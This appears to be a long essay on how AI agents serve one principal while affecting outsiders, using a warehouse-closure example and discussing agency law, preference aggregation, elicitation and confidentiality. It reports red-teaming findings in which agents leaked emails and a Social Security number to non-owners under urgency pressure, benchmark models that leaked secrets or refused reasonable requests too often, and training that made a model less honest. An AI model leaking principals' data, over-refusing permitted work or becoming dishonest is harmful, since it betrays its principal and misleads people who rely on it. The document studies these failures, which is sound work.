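Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that people who act on behalf of others have a duty of loyalty under the law of agency. Everything an agent does in that role must be for the principal's benefit. An agent who receives $10,000 to buy goods, finds them for $9,000 and keeps the difference breaks this duty. Riedl and Desai worry that an AI agent might similarly favor the company that runs it, for example by choosing a $450 offer over a $425 one because that company has a deal with the seller.

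The duty of loyalty protects principals from agents who serve themselves or someone else, but it doesn't require an agent to ignore other people's interests. A principal cannot authorize an agent to break the law. An agent also has implied authority to do what it reasonably understands the task to require. Asking the foreman about the yard would probably fall within that authority unless the chief wanted secrecy, but promising the drivers a later closing date would not. Agency law also encourages agents to disclose whom they act for, so the agent should tell the foreman it is asking for the chief.

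Agency law deals with human agents, so it is only a guide to how an AI agent should behave. It treats the chief executive as an agent of the company. An AI system loyal only to the chief executive could help that executive put their own bonus ahead of the company's interests.

The case for loyalty is that an agent that uses its own judgment to weigh the chief's goals against other people's is making a choice nobody authorized it to make. The chief can't predict that choice but still has to answer for it to the board. The case against is that loyalty to one side works best when the other side is also represented. A lawyer can leave the opponent's interests to the opponent's lawyer, but the packer has no representative and doesn't know that anyone is making a decision. Defenders of loyalty can reply that labor law and unions exist to protect the packer, and that an agent that advocates for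 the packer without asking them might argue for the wrong thing.

The two sides have less reason to disagree about what the agent should tell the chief. Under agency law, agents should pass on facts the principal would want to know. A loyal agent can report that the plan leaves 20 people without notice and still carry out whatever the chief decides.

Developers' rules take a similar middle position. In its constitution of January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to show consideration to people who are not its principals, but mainly to those taking part in a conversation. That fits the foreman who answers the agent's questions better than a driver the agent never contacts. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect users' right to decide things "within their own life and purview", and to voice any concerns and then do as they wish. Closing a warehouse is within the chief's purview, though it mostly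 affects other people's lives.

OpenAI's October 2025 rules are meant to prevent serious harm to users "or others". In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explained that an agent that must fill in missing details should carefully control its side effects in the real world. Blocking the fire station would be such a side effect. So under both companies' rules, the agent should avoid harming outsiders but doesn't have to give them a say.

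### How agents treat outsiders now

Agents don't reliably follow even these limited rules. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts, chat access and computers, and 20 AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. One agent gave a list of 124 emails to a researcher who was not its owner after he said time was running out. It then gave him the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number that appeared in an email, but disclosed it when a researcher asked for the whole email.

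Shapira and colleagues say such agents have no "stakeholder model", meaning a coherent picture of whom they serve, whom they are dealing with, whom their actions might affect and what they owe each. The agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully. The researchers were looking for failures, so their cases show what can go wrong but not how often.

In the warehouse, an agent like this could give some outsiders too much influence and others too little. If the sales manager emails it five times about the customer's deliveries, it may rearrange the schedule without asking the chief. The packer, who doesn't have its address, would have no influence on the schedule.

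A company might try to prevent this by ranking the people who give the agent instructions. Yang and colleagues tested whether 26 models could follow such a ranking when several users gave instructions at once. If an engineer's request conflicted with the chief executive's, for example, the model was supposed to follow the executive's. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out its instructions correctly 86% of the time when the users agreed and 62% when they conflicted. Accuracy fell less in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 94.2% to 86.8%, and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 from 94.2% to 91.2%.

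The models did worse at arranging meetings, where they had to find out when several people were free. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded 80.1% of the time. Its success rate was 85.2% when participants gave their full availability and 75.0% when they gave only part of it.

These tests measure how well an agent obeys a ranking the researchers chose. An agent with a perfect score would always put the chief's wishes above the foreman's, which could be what worries the foreman. Yang and colleagues say their ranking is not a recommendation, and that relying on seniority alone could reinforce existing power inequalities.

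Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested loyalty more directly. Their benchmark, PrincipalBench, has an agent act for one person while talking to another who wants something different. In one example, the agent is selling a used car for $15,000 and must not reveal that the owner would take $12,000. The agent can fail by revealing the figure, giving in to pressure or refusing the owner's reasonable requests.

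Nine of the 13 models failed their principal in at most 19.5% of trials, and one failed in 46%. The other three, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B, failed in 53.6% to 75.3%, mostly because they refused too often. Training and prompting could reduce either leaks or refusals, but Li and Shi found no method that kept both low. The other party in these trials was always a language model. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate for customers.

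The most loyal agent on this test might be bad at consulting people. To improve loyalty, Li and Shi instruct the agent to treat the other party as a stranger whose claims of urgency are negotiating tactics. That makes sense when the stranger is trying to buy a car at a low price. But if the foreman says that trucks will block the fire station by eight o'clock, an agent with these instructions might refuse to change the schedule.

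Training an agent to be tough may also affect its honesty. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's report that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to hostile agents accidentally contributed to dishonesty. When Anthropic removed that training for Opus 4.8, the model became more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

### Adding up what people want

Suppose the agent has found the right people and tries to account for all their preferences. It asks three groups to score two plans from 0 to 10. The finance team likes the fast closure because it saves rent, and the drivers like it because they won't have to serve two sites for months. But the night shift at South would have to work 12 weeks of overtime.

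| Plan | Finance team | Drivers | Night shift | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast closure | 9 | 8 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| Phased closure | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |

An aggregation rule turns several people's preferences into one choice. The fast closure wins if the rule is to pick the highest total, and it also wins a majority vote, by two groups to one. The phased closure wins if the rule is to do the best for whoever is worst off.

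Choosing the plan with the highest total still requires deciding how much each group counts. If the finance team and the drivers count equally, the phased closure wins when the night shift counts for more than 1.75 times as much as either. The phased closure could also win simply because the night shift has more people. If there are 10 people in finance, 30 drivers and 40 people on the night shift, and each person gives their group's score, the fast closure gets 370 points and the phased closure gets 400.

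People may also change their scores once they know the rule. If the night shift gives the fast closure 0 and the phased closure 10, the phased closure wins 20 to 17, although nobody's real preferences have changed. If the other groups also exaggerate, the fast closure wins again.

Asking people only to rank the options avoids comparing one group's 8 with another's 5, but it creates a different problem. Suppose the chief adds a third option, keeping North open:

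| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance team | Fast | Phased | Keep North |
| Drivers | Keep North | Fast | Phased |
| Night shift | Phased | Keep North | Fast |

Two groups prefer the fast closure to the phased one, two prefer the phased closure to keeping North, and two prefer keeping North to the fast closure. Whatever the chief picks, a majority would rather have something else.

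The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no clever voting method can get rid of this kind of difficulty. His theorem applies when at least two people rank three or more options. It concerns rules that turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
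- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

A chief who decides alone satisfies the first two conditions by violating the third, so an agent with a single principal never faces the problem. The theorem does not apply to scores because they contain more information than rankings, but someone must then decide that a driver's 8 means the same as a finance manager's 8.

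Somebody also has to choose the weights. Bachmann and colleagues, who write about how society could control AI development, think people should settle such questions democratically, perhaps through a council with expert advisers. In a company, the chief executive will probably choose them, and a chief executive who already knows the scores can choose weights that produce the plan they wanted.

### Models that choose the rule themselves

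If the chief asks the agent for the best plan for everyone, the agent has to use some rule for combining their preferences, whether or not it mentions one. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested how three models do this. Each case gave two people's ratings of five options. In 1,200 of the cases, the option with the highest total rating was different from the one favored by concern for the worse-off person. Half of these cases used random ratings and half real people's movie ratings.

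When the request didn't specify who should choose the rule, the models nearly always picked an option without first asking. But they didn't favor the same kind of option:

| Model | Picked an option without asking | Picked the highest total, random ratings | Picked the highest total, movie ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3% | 95.5% | 55.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.9% | 43.9% | 26.9% |
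| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.1% | 59.2% | 60.9% |

The last two columns count only cases in which the model picked an option. Almost all the other picks were the best option for the worse-off person. All three models applied either rule perfectly when told which to use, so an inability to do the arithmetic doesn't explain the differences between them. Repeating an identical request changed the choice in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model.

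A chief who gave the warehouse scores to two different models could therefore get two different plans, each with a sensible explanation. Whether the night shift works 12 weeks of overtime might depend on which model the company subscribes to.

This behavior changed almost completely when the user said that the model shouldn't decide how to trade off the two people's preferences. The models then picked an option in only one of 3,600 responses. In nearly all the others, they explained which option each approach would favor and asked the user to choose. When the user told them to choose the approach themselves, they always picked an option.

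### One shared agent or one agent each

The night shift might do better with its own agent to argue for it. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one agent that served everybody with teams in which each person had an agent of their own. They used 77 scenarios in four settings where people had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The table gives some results for teams whose agents could message each other:

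| Setting and measure | Model | One shared agent | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: share of the best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls: patients booked successfully | Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% |
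| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls: patients booked successfully | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.6% | 56.9% |

In a fourth setting, groups of people ordered food or booked trips together, and one member made a special request, such as to eat early because of medication. A shared agent honored the request about twice as often as a team did.

The separate agents often failed for ordinary reasons, such as missed messages. In the food and travel tasks, someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed trials with a rule that no agent could complete the order while it had unread messages. With Claude Opus 5, 73.1% of these trials succeeded, compared with 45.5% when rerun without the rule. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's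 success rate from 70.5% to 95.3% across all scenarios, compared with 84.3% for the shared agent. So separate agents don't have to do worse than a shared one, but they need rules about how to work together.

Part of the result also depends on what counts as a good outcome. For the computing budget and the software release, the researchers used the highest-total rule, giving each job a value and adding up the values of the completed jobs. An agent that pushes hard for a user whose jobs have low value will reduce the team's score while doing what its user wanted. The experiment doesn't show which arrangement people would think was fairer.

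Unlike the chief's agent, which acts only for the chief, the shared agent in these experiments received requests directly from every user and served all of them. The results are a reason to let people at both warehouses tell one agent what they need, but not to leave everything to an agent that only the chief can instruct.

### Settling a conflict or reporting it

An agent that settles the conflict itself might send the chief a plan for a fast closure and never mention the night shift. The chief would then decide on 12 weeks of overtime without knowing it. An agent that reports the conflict could write: "Finance and the drivers prefer the fast closure. The night shift scores it 1 out of 10 because of the overtime. Everyone scores the phased closure 5. How much weight do you want to give the night shift?"

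Reporting can also lead to a better plan. The scores compare only two plans, but the reason for the 1 suggests a third. If the company hired temporary staff for the night shift, the fast closure might score 8 with finance, 8 with the drivers and 6 with the night shift. It would then have both the highest total and the highest minimum, so nobody would need to choose between the rules. People in a meeting often find such compromises because they hear why someone objects, but an agent that sends only a total leaves out the reasons that could lead to one.

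But reporting conflicts takes up the chief's time. A large closure could involve hundreds of small conflicts, and a chief who receives all of them may stop reading. Du's results suggest that models would not always stop asking when they should. In some cases the two people had different favorites but both rules chose the same option. When told to leave the trade-off to the user, Claude Sonnet 5 picked that option 65.3% of the time, Qwen 3.6 Plus 20.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 1.0%.

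The chief could let the agent settle conflicts that are small and easy to reverse, such as which of two drivers gets the earlier slot on Tuesday, as long as it keeps a list of them. It should report a conflict when reasonable rules would lead to different choices and somebody could lose a lot, or when the company can't undo the choice, as with giving notice on the North lease.

Reporting to the chief doesn't protect the night shift from the chief. In Du's test, the user who chose between two people's conflicting preferences was one of those two people. The chief is in a similar position, because the fast closure brings the $4 million sooner. If the company wants someone with less stake in the result to decide, such as the board or a staff representative, the agent has to send them its report too.

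The agent's summary can also influence the choice. "The fast closure wins by 18 to 15" and "the fast closure leaves one group at 1 out of 10" are both true, but a chief who reads only one of them may choose differently depending on which it is. The agent should report every score and its source, because otherwise the chief can't tell whether the night shift gave that 1 or the agent guessed it from old emails.

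## Asking the people who are absent

The planning agent can ask the night shift how they would score the fast closure instead of guessing from old emails. Finding out what people want by asking them or observing their choices is called preference elicitation. The agent could message everyone at both warehouses in an afternoon, but each question takes somebody's time and may delay the plan, so the agent has to decide which questions are worth asking. It can use the same method to decide whether to ask about a preference or a fact, and a fact makes the simpler example.

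### What a question is worth

The method has four steps:

1. List the possible plans and whatever the agent is unsure about, with a probability for each possibility.
2. For each question, work out how much better the decision should turn out with the answer than without it, and subtract the cost of asking.
3. Ask the question with the highest net value, and use the answer to update the probabilities.
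4. Repeat until no remaining question is worth its cost.

The expected improvement in step 2 is the value of information. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give a formula for it that amounts to

V(q) = Σ P(a) × max E[U(x) | a] − max E[U(x)]

Here *q* is a question, *a* is a possible answer, *P(a)* is the chance of that answer, and *E[U(x)]* is how good the agent expects plan *x* to be for its user. Each "max" takes the value of the best plan, and Σ adds up the results for all the possible answers. The first part is therefore how well the user can expect to do if the agent chooses after hearing the answer, and the second part is how well the user can expect to do if it chooses now. The agent should ask if *V(q)* outweighs the burden of asking.

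Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the South dock can take North's trucks:

| Plan | Dock can cope (0.8) | Dock can't cope (0.2) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast closure | +$4 million | −$6 million | $2.0 million |
| Phased closure | +$1.5 million | +$1.5 million | $1.5 million |

If the operations chief doesn't ask the foreman, the chief should choose the fast closure, which has an expected gain of $2.0 million. If the chief asks and the foreman will answer truthfully, the chief can choose the fast closure after a yes and the phased one after a no. The expected gain is then 0.8 × $4 million + 0.2 × $1.5 million = $3.5 million, so asking is worth $1.5 million. All of that value comes from the 0.2 chance that the foreman says no, because switching to the phased closure then leaves the company $7.5 million better off than a fast closure that would fail.

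The value of asking depends on how sure the agent already is. If it were 99% sure that the dock could cope, the same question would be worth only $75,000, and the agent shouldn't ask it if waiting for the answer would cost $100,000. An overconfident agent will therefore skip questions it ought to ask, and its calculation will seem to justify this.

An unreliable answer is worth less. Suppose the foreman always says no when the dock can't cope, but also says no half the time when it can. A yes, which has a 0.4 chance, still means the dock can cope. After a no, there is a two-thirds chance that the dock can cope, so the fast closure is worth about $0.7 million and the chief should choose the phased one. The expected gain is 0.4 × $4 million + 0.6 × $1.5 million = $2.5 million, so asking is worth only $0.5 million. If the foreman said no at least three-quarters of the time when the dock could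 cope, asking would be worth nothing, because the fast closure would be at least as good a choice whatever the answer.

An agent that values questions one at a time can also stop asking too soon. Suppose South can take the trucks only if it has both enough forklifts and enough dock staff, and the agent gives each an independent 0.7 chance. The fast closure then looks worse than the phased closure. Good news about either the forklifts or the staff alone would raise the fast closure's expected gain to only $1.0 million, still less than the phased closure's. Asking either question alone is therefore worth nothing, but asking both is worth about $1.2 million. Pranav M R and colleagues also note that a question can be useful because it makes a later one useful.

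### Questions that the calculation leaves out

The agent could ask the 20 temporary packers at North whether they would prefer more notice or a cash payment. But if *U* measures only the company's gain, the best plan gives them neither, whatever they answer. Their answers can't raise *U*, and asking for them lowers it, so the agent never asks.

A more capable agent would reach the same result, because the calculation is correct for the principal's goals. An agent that values information only by how much it serves those goals never has a reason to ask about an interest the principal doesn't care about. It asks the foreman a question because the dock could cost the company $6 million, but it doesn't ask the packers anything.

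Suppose the chief agrees to spend $60,000 on the packers, who are equally likely to prefer notice or cash. Their preferred option is worth $60,000 to them and the other is worth $40,000, so asking which they prefer would raise their expected benefit by $10,000. If the chief counts a dollar of benefit to the packers as much as a dollar of profit, the agent should ask as long as asking costs less than $10,000. If the chief gives their benefit no weight, asking is again worth nothing, so the agent has no reason to find out what the packers want until somebody decides that they count.

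Research on AI interviewers often makes a similar assumption. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) simulates how language models' own preferences affect which information they seek. It treats the model asking the questions as the judge of what is worth learning, though it acknowledges that other people may value the information.

The calculation also leaves out anything the agent hasn't thought of. If its list of uncertainties doesn't include trucks blocking the fire station, it will assign no value to calling the station. A company could address both gaps by requiring the agent to ask every affected group at least one open question, whatever the calculation shows.

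### When the agent has no probabilities

An agent that knows nothing about South may have no basis for the figure of 0.8. It can instead use minimax regret, which doesn't require probabilities. Craig Boutilier and colleagues developed methods for eliciting preferences with it in the 2000s. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) defines the regret of a decision as what someone loses by taking it instead of the one that would have been best. The agent finds the largest regret each plan could cause and picks the plan with the smallest.

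If the dock can cope, the phased closure will leave the chief $2.5 million worse off than the fast one would have. If it can't, the fast closure will leave the chief $7.5 million worse off than the phased one would have. The phased closure has the smaller maximum regret, so the agent recommends it. This method is cautious, and sometimes expensive, because it doesn't take into account how likely each case is. The agent would recommend the phased closure even if the dock were almost certain to cope.

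Boutilier and colleagues used the method mainly when a person's preferences were unknown. Suppose the agent must choose between two shift schedules, and the company has agreed to count the night shift's burden as a cost. One schedule saves the company $100,000 but needs 5,000 hours of overtime. The agent knows only that the night shift would want $10 to $40 extra per hour to make up for it, so the burden is between $50,000 and $200,000. The agent asks, "Would an extra $25 an hour make up for the overtime?"

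| What the agent knows | Largest regret with overtime | Largest regret without overtime | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the $10–$40 range | $100,000 | $50,000 | No overtime |
| The night shift answered yes | $25,000 | $50,000 | Overtime |
| The night shift answered no | $100,000 | $0 | No overtime |

One question cuts the minimax regret, the largest regret the agent has to accept, from $50,000 to at most $25,000. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) describes how the process continues. The agent calculates the minimax regret, asks a question, uses the answer to narrow the range, and calculates again. It can stop when the remaining regret is too small to matter. With many possible plans, though, the calculation may be too hard to do directly.

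An agent that stops asking questions as soon as it can make today's choice may know too little to make the next one. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026), a study of heart transplant policies, instead tries to learn how much each stakeholder values each goal, so that the answers remain useful when the available policies change. If the chief will be planning around the same night shift for years, the agent has a similar reason to learn more than the decision about this closure requires.

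### Language models that ask questions

These methods work best with a prepared list of questions, while a language model can ask about anything in ordinary words. In an early test, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, 2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 question people for five minutes. The topics were which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Other participants instead wrote a short paragraph about their preferences. GPT-4 then predicted each person's decisions on new cases.

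The study had 388 participants. Questioning them led to better predictions than their written paragraphs did in 6 of 10 comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs on all three topics, though the study was too small to confirm the advantage on the question of stealing bread. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing. Their paragraphs were sometimes wrong as well as incomplete. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted one that ended in ".edu".

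Newer work trains models to ask better questions. Pranav M R and colleagues took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, question a simulated user who knew the full description. They trained the model by rewarding it for the share of missing details that appeared in its final description. With one question allowed per missing detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained model 78.2%. Both recovered about 14% when they couldn't ask questions, so the training improved the model's questions rather than its guesses.

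The researchers then tested both versions with 76 people, who tried to reproduce a photograph by describing it and answering questions for as long as they liked. With the trained model, people answered an average of 2.81 questions per picture instead of 4.90, and the results were closer to the photograph. The questions and answers were longer, so people exchanged more words with the model overall, but they finished about a minute and a half sooner.

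When the trained model could decide how many questions to ask the simulated users, it still stopped too early and recovered fewer details than when it had to ask one question for each missing detail. Larger models from 2026 also ask too rarely, as the tests with missing constraints showed.

People in this experiment could look at the photograph whenever they liked, but the foreman has no picture of the right closure plan. The training also rewarded the model only for learning what its own user wanted. A developer could use the same method to train an agent to question a simulated foreman, but would have to reward it separately for learning what the packers want.

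### Written instructions and past choices

The agent could also learn from people's past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared this with written instructions. In the study, 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted each person's choices on 13 new pairs from either the earlier choices or the instructions.

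| What the model received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

As few as two earlier choices worked as well as the instructions people wrote, provided the choices came from the more difficult pairs. The problem seems to be how people write about their preferences, since instructions that the model wrote from the 13 choices reached 73%. Results were similar with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

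The advantage of three points is an average, and people differed widely. Past choices worked better for 46% of them and instructions for 28%. People were also poor at judging which would work better for them: when they had to pick one and the two differed in accuracy, 56% picked the better one, which is not reliably more than chance. If the chief's instructions conflict with the chief's past decisions, which of them the agent follows may also depend on the model. Given both, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%.

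The foreman may likewise find it easier to choose between two schedules than to describe a good one. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a language model interviewed people and another model used the transcripts to predict their answers to 25 dilemmas. The researchers concluded that such interviews reveal people's traits but not how they make decisions. The agent may therefore learn more by asking "Would you rather work 12 weeks of overtime or six months of split shifts?" than by asking "What matters to you at work?"

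Past choices at work are harder to interpret than choices between lotteries. A packer may have taken every night shift because the company offered nothing else, and a driver may have accepted every extra run out of fear of refusing. The agent would interpret both records as willingness. Most people at North have never been through a closure, so their records contain no similar choice.

### Answers that serve the person who gives them

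The foreman may say no, even if South could cope, to avoid overtime. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a decision maker can learn from someone who wants a slightly different decision, when there is no penalty for lying and nobody can check what the person says.

Suppose the foreman knows how many weeks the move needs, and the chief thinks any length from 10 to 20 weeks is equally likely. The chief wants to allow exactly the time needed, while the foreman always wants one week more than that. If the chief believed any number the foreman gave, the foreman would add a week. The chief would expect this and subtract a week, so the foreman would have a reason to add two, and soon the chief could not learn the time needed from an exact number.

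The foreman can still be honest if the answer is vaguer. The chief could take "short" to mean 10 to 13 weeks and "long" to mean 13 to 20, and plan for the middle of each range, 11.5 or 16.5 weeks. If the move needs exactly 13 weeks, the foreman wants 14, which is 2.5 weeks from either plan. If it needs less, the foreman prefers the 11.5-week plan, and if it needs more, the 16.5-week plan, so the foreman gains nothing by lying. But if the foreman wanted at least 2.5 extra weeks, even the vaguer answer would be unreliable, and the chief could only plan for 15 weeks whatever the foreman said.

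The agent can do better if it can check the answer. In the model of dissent described earlier, the transport manager could hide the result of a trial but couldn't falsify it, and so still had a reason to produce evidence. The agent could ask the foreman for similar evidence, such as a recording of trucks turning in the yard. It could also ask a driver who wants the move to finish quickly and so has a reason to bias the answer in the opposite direction.

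Or the chief could remove the foreman's reason to mislead. In the dock example, a truthful answer was worth $1.5 million and an unreliable one $0.5 million. If the foreman says no only because of the overtime, the chief could promise to spend $200,000 on temporary staff, which is far less than the $1 million gained from a truthful answer.

### Whether employees are franker with an AI

Many employees keep quiet because they expect speaking up to be useless or dangerous. An AI interviewer might make speaking up feel less dangerous, and some evidence supports this. In *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders*, Wang, Sun and colleagues asked people in China to imagine a problem at work and rate how willing they would be to tell their boss about it. In the first of three experiments, willingness averaged 7.13 out of 9 when the boss was an algorithm and 6.70 when it was a person. In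 the second, the difference appeared when the problem was how the boss had divided up the work, but not when it was conflict between colleagues.

These participants were imagining the situation, so their jobs were not at risk. Their imagined boss was also the algorithm itself, whereas the warehouse agent reports to a human chief. The foreman may fear the chief just as much when the agent asks the questions.

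Results from real interviews are mixed. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 people felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them. Most respondents in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) reported being at least as comfortable discussing sensitive topics with an AI as with a person. But only six people in the second round of the survey, and none in the first, said they were more comfortable with the AI.

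An AI may also collect more information without making people more candid. *Can AI interview?* (Rogers and Carlsen, 2026) randomly assigned 41 students to a text interview with either an AI or a trained but inexperienced person. The AI asked more than twice as many questions in about the same time and got roughly 65% more text. Only students in the AI interviews skipped questions, perhaps because it is easier to ignore a machine. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), the large hiring experiment described earlier, also found that AI interviews were associated with more hiring-relevant information. But job applicants want to tell an interviewer about themselves, while workers on a night shift that skips a safety check have good reason to keep quiet about it.

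The employees with the most to complain about may trust an AI interviewer least. *Can Conversational Listening Fix a Weak Culture of Employee Voice?* reports a survey of more than 4,200 employees by Perceptyx, which sells tools for collecting staff feedback. About 60% felt safe giving candid feedback to a conversational AI, but trust and feelings of safety were up to 30 percentage points lower among disengaged employees than among fully engaged ones. Some workers have called AI exit interviews "gross" and "disrespectful", according to IBTimes UK's *Businesses Turn to AI Exit Interviews*.

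None of this directly tests whether employees tell their employer's AI more than they would tell a manager. In *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance*, Tamme and Levin (2026) proposed an experiment that would come much closer. They plan to randomly assign about 2,000 consultants to weekly conversations with an AI, surveys and coaching run by people, or no organized way to give feedback. They expect AI to be better at gathering suggestions and worse at making people feel heard, but the proposal contains no results yet.

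Managers may not use AI for the topics where frankness matters most. In *Delegating (or not) to machines*, Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues (2027) told 599 managers they would lead a team and asked how they wanted to collect its feedback on several topics. On average, the managers chose an AI assistant for 71% of operational topics, such as deadlines, but only 31% of sensitive ones, such as bullying. The wider set of studies suggests that managers worried about seeming not to care.

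### Confidentiality

Employees have good reason to ask where their answers will go. *What Does Success Look Like?* (2025), a study of an AI that helps people think about their meetings, warns that an employer could use what people tell such a system in negotiations and performance reviews. It recommends that people know who can see their answers. The warehouse agent should therefore tell employees who can see theirs before it asks the first question, and the company should enforce those limits on access in the software so that the chief can't remove them later.

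Leaving out names is often not enough to keep a source anonymous. If the agent reports that two of South's bays are too short for the long trailers, the chief will know it came from the foreman. The facts that only one person knows are the most valuable to collect, and their source is the hardest to keep anonymous. The agent could let the foreman approve the wording before the chief sees it, or present the fact as something for the chief to verify from the floor plan.

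A promise of confidentiality can also conflict with the agent's duty to keep the chief informed, since the chief would want to know about the skipped safety check. The agent can't honestly promise the night shift confidentiality unless the chief has agreed to it first. Even then, the company may have to act on a danger the shift reports. The chief could instead promise not to punish anyone for what they report, and to lower the loading rate if the shift can't do the check and keep up the current rate.

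### Too many questions and leading questions

People get tired of answering questions. Participants in the photograph experiment could answer up to 15 questions per picture and expected a bonus for good results, but they typically stopped after three. Pranav M R and colleagues had also trained a version of the model with simulated users who might stop at any time, hoping it would learn to ask the most valuable questions first. When tested with impatient simulated users, this version did no better than the one trained with patient users.

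If the foreman will answer only three questions, an agent that ranks its questions by their value to the chief will ask about trucks, forklifts and bays. "What would make this easier for you?" may rank fourth, in which case the foreman will never see it. The agent should keep one of the three for the foreman's own concerns. It can check the company's records first so that it doesn't use the other two on facts already recorded there.

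People may prefer that the agent ask for their reactions, even if it could spare them questions by inferring those reactions from their messages or behavior. *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025) asked people about an AI that helps to run meetings. They wanted it to ask how they felt rather than infer it, even when they were told to assume that it could read their reactions perfectly. They wanted to control what it told the host.

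The wording of a question can change the answer. In a 1974 experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, people who had watched a film of a car crash gave higher speed estimates when the question used "smashed" instead of "hit". An agent that has already drafted a fast closure might ask, "South can handle nine trucks an hour, can't it?" A foreman who wants to seem cooperative may agree. The agent could avoid suggesting an answer by asking, "How many trucks an hour can South handle, and what happens after that?" The company could have a second agent write the questions without knowing which plan the chief prefers, and keep the exact wording with the answers so anyone can check it.

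### Views that people form by talking

Asking people for their preferences usually assumes that they already have them. The night shift may have no settled view of a phased closure until someone explains what it would mean, and may change that view after hearing from the drivers. An agent that interviews everyone separately could accurately report opinions that people would change if they talked to each other.

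Li and Tamkin's team looked for signs that answering GPT-4's questions had changed people's preferences by comparing their later decisions with those of people who had written paragraphs instead. They found no overall shift. That is some reassurance that the questions weren't leading, but a five-minute exchange with a machine is weak evidence of how an hour with colleagues might change people's preferences. The comparison could also miss changes in opposite directions that cancel out.

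An agent can reproduce part of a discussion by questioning people in rounds, without anyone having to disagree with the chief in front of others. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, participants give their opinions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The agent could tell the drivers, "The night shift opposes the fast closure because it means 12 weeks of overtime. Does that change your answer?" The drivers might lower their score of 8, or suggest temporary staff.

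The agent would still decide which reasons to pass on and how to word them, so it could steer the result without meaning to. Quoting people directly, with their permission, would reduce that risk. Bargaining through rounds of messages is also slow. If the drivers would take the early shift in return for keeping their routes, and the night shift would accept some overtime in return for a fixed end date, they could probably agree faster in a meeting. The agent could propose that meeting and use the reasons it has collected as the agenda.

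## Predicting what absent people would say

The drivers and the night shift can't meet to discuss the closure while the chief is keeping it secret. The agent can't question them either until the lawyers clear the announcement, so it may try to predict their answers from old emails, staff surveys and what it knows about people in similar jobs. It would then be acting as a proxy, a person or model that speaks for someone absent.

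Proxies can do three different tasks:

| Task | Example | What would show success |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a person's answer | "The night shift would score the fast closure 1 out of 10" | The night shift gives the same score when someone asks |
| Raise a viewpoint that nobody present holds | "Someone living near South might worry about trucks at night" | The chief learns of a concern worth checking |
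| Speak with a person's authority | "The customer accepts a week without deliveries" | The customer gave the proxy the power to agree |

Finding real problems, predicting what absent people would say, and agreeing to something on their behalf are different tasks, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. An invented neighbor might raise a real problem that none of South's actual neighbors would have mentioned. A model that predicted the customer's answers perfectly would still have no authority to sign for the customer. The customer's lawyer might have that authority but be a poor judge of what the customer wants.

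### Relatives who speak for patients

Doctors have the same problem when a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia. In the US they usually ask a surrogate, either someone the patient chose or the next of kin, to make the decision the patient would have made. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies of how accurately surrogates do this. Researchers asked people which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and separately asked their surrogates to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin, and talking about treatment beforehand didn't help.

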